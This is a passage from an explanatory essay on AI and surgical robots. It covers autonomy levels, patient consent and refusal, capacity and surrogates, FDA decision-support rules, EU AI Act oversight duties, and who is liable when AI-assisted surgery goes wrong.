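Surgical robots raise the same issue on a larger scale. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, sets out six levels of autonomy proposed by Yang and colleagues:

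| Level | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Performs the whole operation |
| 1 | Assists | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out specific tasks | Assigns the tasks and controls the rest |
| 3 | Carries out a strategy | Selects the strategy |
| 4 | Makes decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole procedure | Nothing |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 and placed 86% at Level 1. Only 6% reached Level 3. In a column that gives his own views, not those of the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, but that describes ordinary practice poorly.

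Jacobs also writes that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists the system that did this, SRT-H, as tested on pig organs outside the body. Its developers reported success on all eight gallbladders they tried. That was an impressive technical result, but with only eight attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Organs outside the body also do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

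### What the patient decides

The surgeon judges which options are medically reasonable to offer, and the patient chooses among them. The man with colon cancer cannot require a surgeon to perform an operation she believes would do him more harm than good. He also does not control the 15% threshold for intensive-care beds, because other patients need those beds too.

Researchers sometimes decide how to weigh a treatment's risks and benefits before the patient has a say. *Decision analysis and reinforcement learning in surgical decision-making* (Loftus, Filiberto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a breast cancer trial known as Z0011. Patients who kept their remaining armpit lymph nodes had fewer complications. When designing the trial, the researchers had set 6% as the largest loss of survival they would accept, but some patients might have set a stricter limit. A system that recommends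 treatment based on such trials can reproduce the researchers' priorities without showing them.

Patients often have little authority in practice, even without an algorithm. In a systematic review that Loftus and colleagues summarise, only 36% of patients and surgeons regarded their consultation as shared decision-making. In another review, about one in seven surgical patients regretted the decision.

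Valid consent requires the patient to understand the operation, its main risks and the alternatives, and to choose freely. Koliou and colleagues distinguish this from whether the AI's contribution matters enough to disclose and whether the hospital may lawfully use the patient's data. They see little need to tell each patient that software corrected the grammar of an approved leaflet. Disclosure matters more for a personal risk estimate or a ranking of treatments, because an error could change what the patient chooses.

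The surgeon could tell the man with colon cancer, in two sentences, that the 14% figure comes from patients in a national register and that she thinks his own risk is higher because the calculator leaves out his radiotherapy. He would learn more from that than from being told only that the hospital uses AI.

A patient may also refuse the technology. In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss a hypothetical woman whose surgeon offers an AI-assisted robotic operation for severe arm swelling after breast cancer treatment. They argue that the surgeon should admit being unable to know exactly how the system reaches its decisions. Even if evidence showed that the AI-assisted operation had better results, they think the surgeon should respect an informed refusal and either perform the standard operation or refer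 the patient elsewhere. This depends on some surgeons keeping the skills for the standard operation.

People may care who explains the operation as well as what they learn. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised UK study in which participants read about a consent discussion. Of those who read that AI supported it, 87.6% considered the consent valid but only 59.5% were satisfied with the process. Satisfaction exceeded 93% when the same exchange was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon. Participants were responding to written scenarios, so patients facing a real operation might respond differently.

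### Surrogates and emergencies

Some patients lack the capacity to decide, which is the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. Clinicians can misjudge capacity. Loftus and colleagues describe a study of 206 intensive-care patients in which clinicians believed that 45% had capacity, but according to a short test of mental state, 17% did. The test measures abilities such as memory and orientation, so a low score does not prove that someone cannot make a particular decision. But the gap suggests that staff sometimes assume patients can decide because they are awake.

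If a patient lacks capacity, the clinician has to find out who has legal authority to decide, which varies by country. A surrogate's role is usually to report what the patient would have wanted or, if nobody knows, to help judge the patient's best interests. An algorithm's estimate can inform the discussion with the surrogate. Koliou and colleagues insist that AI must not determine capacity or decide who has authority.

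A patient with capacity can refuse treatment even in an emergency. If a woman arrives unconscious with a perforated bowel and nobody can establish her wishes, UK professional guidance allows doctors to give immediately necessary treatment. If POTTER predicts a 60% risk of death with surgery, the surgeon still has to compare this with the risk of not operating and check for any known refusal. Children need separate rules because a parent's permission is not the same as the child's own consent.

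### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the right of clinicians to check a system's advice affects whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest final guidance on an exclusion that Congress created in 2016. The guidance is not binding. To fall outside the legal definition of a device, software must meet four criteria:

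- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and similar equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses and individual test results.
- It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

FDA gives examples that show where surgical software falls:

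| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates risk 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning with the patient | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates as a device |
| Suggests whether chronic back pain needs a spine surgeon | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
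| Suggests care for back pain after an injury, when treatment may be urgent | Regulates as a device |
| Builds a three-dimensional model from scans to plan orthopaedic surgery | Regulates as a device |

Overlays and the Hypotension Prediction Index fail the first criterion because they analyse images and waveforms. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not defined which decisions are time-critical. Decisions about an emergency bowel operation that can wait two hours, for example, could be hard to classify.

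To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, required inputs, training data and validation results. It also recommends that they identify groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely, and that the output alert clinicians to missing or unexpected data. A calculator that treats a blank field as "No" without warning fits poorly with this advice.

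These recommendations would help a surgeon recognise an unfamiliar patient if the list includes the decisive feature. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses, and clinicians who read everything may still miss errors. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability. A more demanding test would show clinicians some wrong recommendations and measure how many they reject.

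A risk calculator for planned surgery may avoid device regulation because surgeons have time to review its estimates, even though a wrong estimate is hard to spot. Regulators oversee software that surgeons have no time to check, but this oversight does not give surgeons more time to check it during an operation.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk because an independent body has to assess them before sale. The people overseeing such a system must be able to:

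- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 does not require a second clinician to confirm each recommendation.

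These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Existing medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Koliou and colleagues cite, limits decisions made without any human involvement when they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A hospital that let an algorithm refuse patients surgery would have to consider this rule, and having a clinician approve every refusal without reviewing it might not exempt the hospital.

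### Who is liable

Suppose an overlay labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct, and the surgeon cuts it. The patient might bring a claim against the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer, each under different rules.

A claim against the surgeon usually requires the patient to prove negligence, meaning that the surgeon's care fell below the standard expected of a competent surgeon and that this caused the injury. An overlay does not remove the surgeon's duty to identify the duct. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that US law gives physicians an incentive to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because departing from that standard exposes them to liability if the patient is harmed. This could discourage a surgeon from following unusual advice that was right for an unusual patient. If following the algorithm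 later became the standard, the same incentive could discourage surgeons from overriding it.

Hospitals may be liable for the negligence of staff they employ and for their own failures, such as installing a system without training surgeons or continuing to use it after a recall notice. Koliou and colleagues recommend recording which output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and how she interpreted it. Without this record, it may be impossible to tell whether the surgeon misread the output or the output was wrong.

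A claim against the manufacturer usually alleges a defective product or an inadequate warning. In the United States, whether the claim can proceed can depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many state-law claims about devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Its decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) lets more claims proceed when a device was allowed on the market because it resembled an older one, which is how most AI devices get there.

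The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely.

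These rules give no simple answer to how courts will divide responsibility for an AI error, a question that *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) describes as unresolved. One reason is that the two sides may dispute what caused the injuries, as they do in the TruDi lawsuits, and a court has to settle that before it can decide who should pay.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

Congdon quotes a surgeon who told researchers that "the responsibility at the end of the day falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. Many patients would find that reassuring, but it is fair only if the surgeon could have prevented the error. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how human operators can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. A hospital can create this problem by calling the surgeon the final decision-maker without giving her a practical way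 to overrule the algorithm.

| Situation | Time to check | Information available | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned operation | Days or weeks | Full record, examination, tests and colleagues' opinions | Strong, unless the hospital discourages overrides |
| Emergency operation | Minutes or hours | Often an incomplete record, and perhaps no account from the patient | Real, but delay may cause harm |
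| Robot making decisions under supervision | Seconds | The camera view and the robot's display | A stop control, useful only if someone can safely continue |

In planned surgery, it is reasonable to hold the surgeon responsible for checking whether an estimate fits her patient. She has time to ask about earlier radiotherapy, look up who was in the training population and get a second opinion if the system recommends a different operation from the one she would. The hospital has to leave room in her schedule for this. If managers count every override against her, she has little authority in practice. Congdon also reports a concern that hospitals might use standardised autonomous systems to treat more patients, leaving less room for surgeons' judgement.

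In an emergency, requiring a second clinician could do more harm than the error the rule was meant to prevent. The surgeon on duty should normally decide, with the patient's consent where possible, and call a colleague only if the colleague can answer in time. The hospital can do much of the checking beforehand by testing the system on its own emergency patients and deciding which outputs to display. At the Istanbul hospital, for example, staff might reasonably show the NSQIP calculator's mortality estimate and hide its infection estimate. Reviewing disagreements afterwards could improve the rule for future patients.

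The mismatch between a surgeon's responsibility and her control is greatest with autonomous robots. If an instrument is 10 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 5 millimetres a second, the supervising surgeon has two seconds to notice the movement, understand the danger and stop the robot. She may manage this if she is watching closely, but that is hard to keep up for hours when the robot seldom needs help. When a robot makes such decisions itself, the manufacturer that designed it and the hospital that chose it should carry more of the responsibility than they do for a risk calculator.

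Stopping the robot is also only the first step in rescuing the patient. Chappell and Teven advise surgeons who are more comfortable with the robot than with open surgery to have a colleague available who can take over and perform an open operation. The need is greater at Level 4, where the supervisor may have spent the previous hour watching. Before such an operation, the patient should know which parts the robot will perform, who can stop it, and whether that person can finish the operation by hand.
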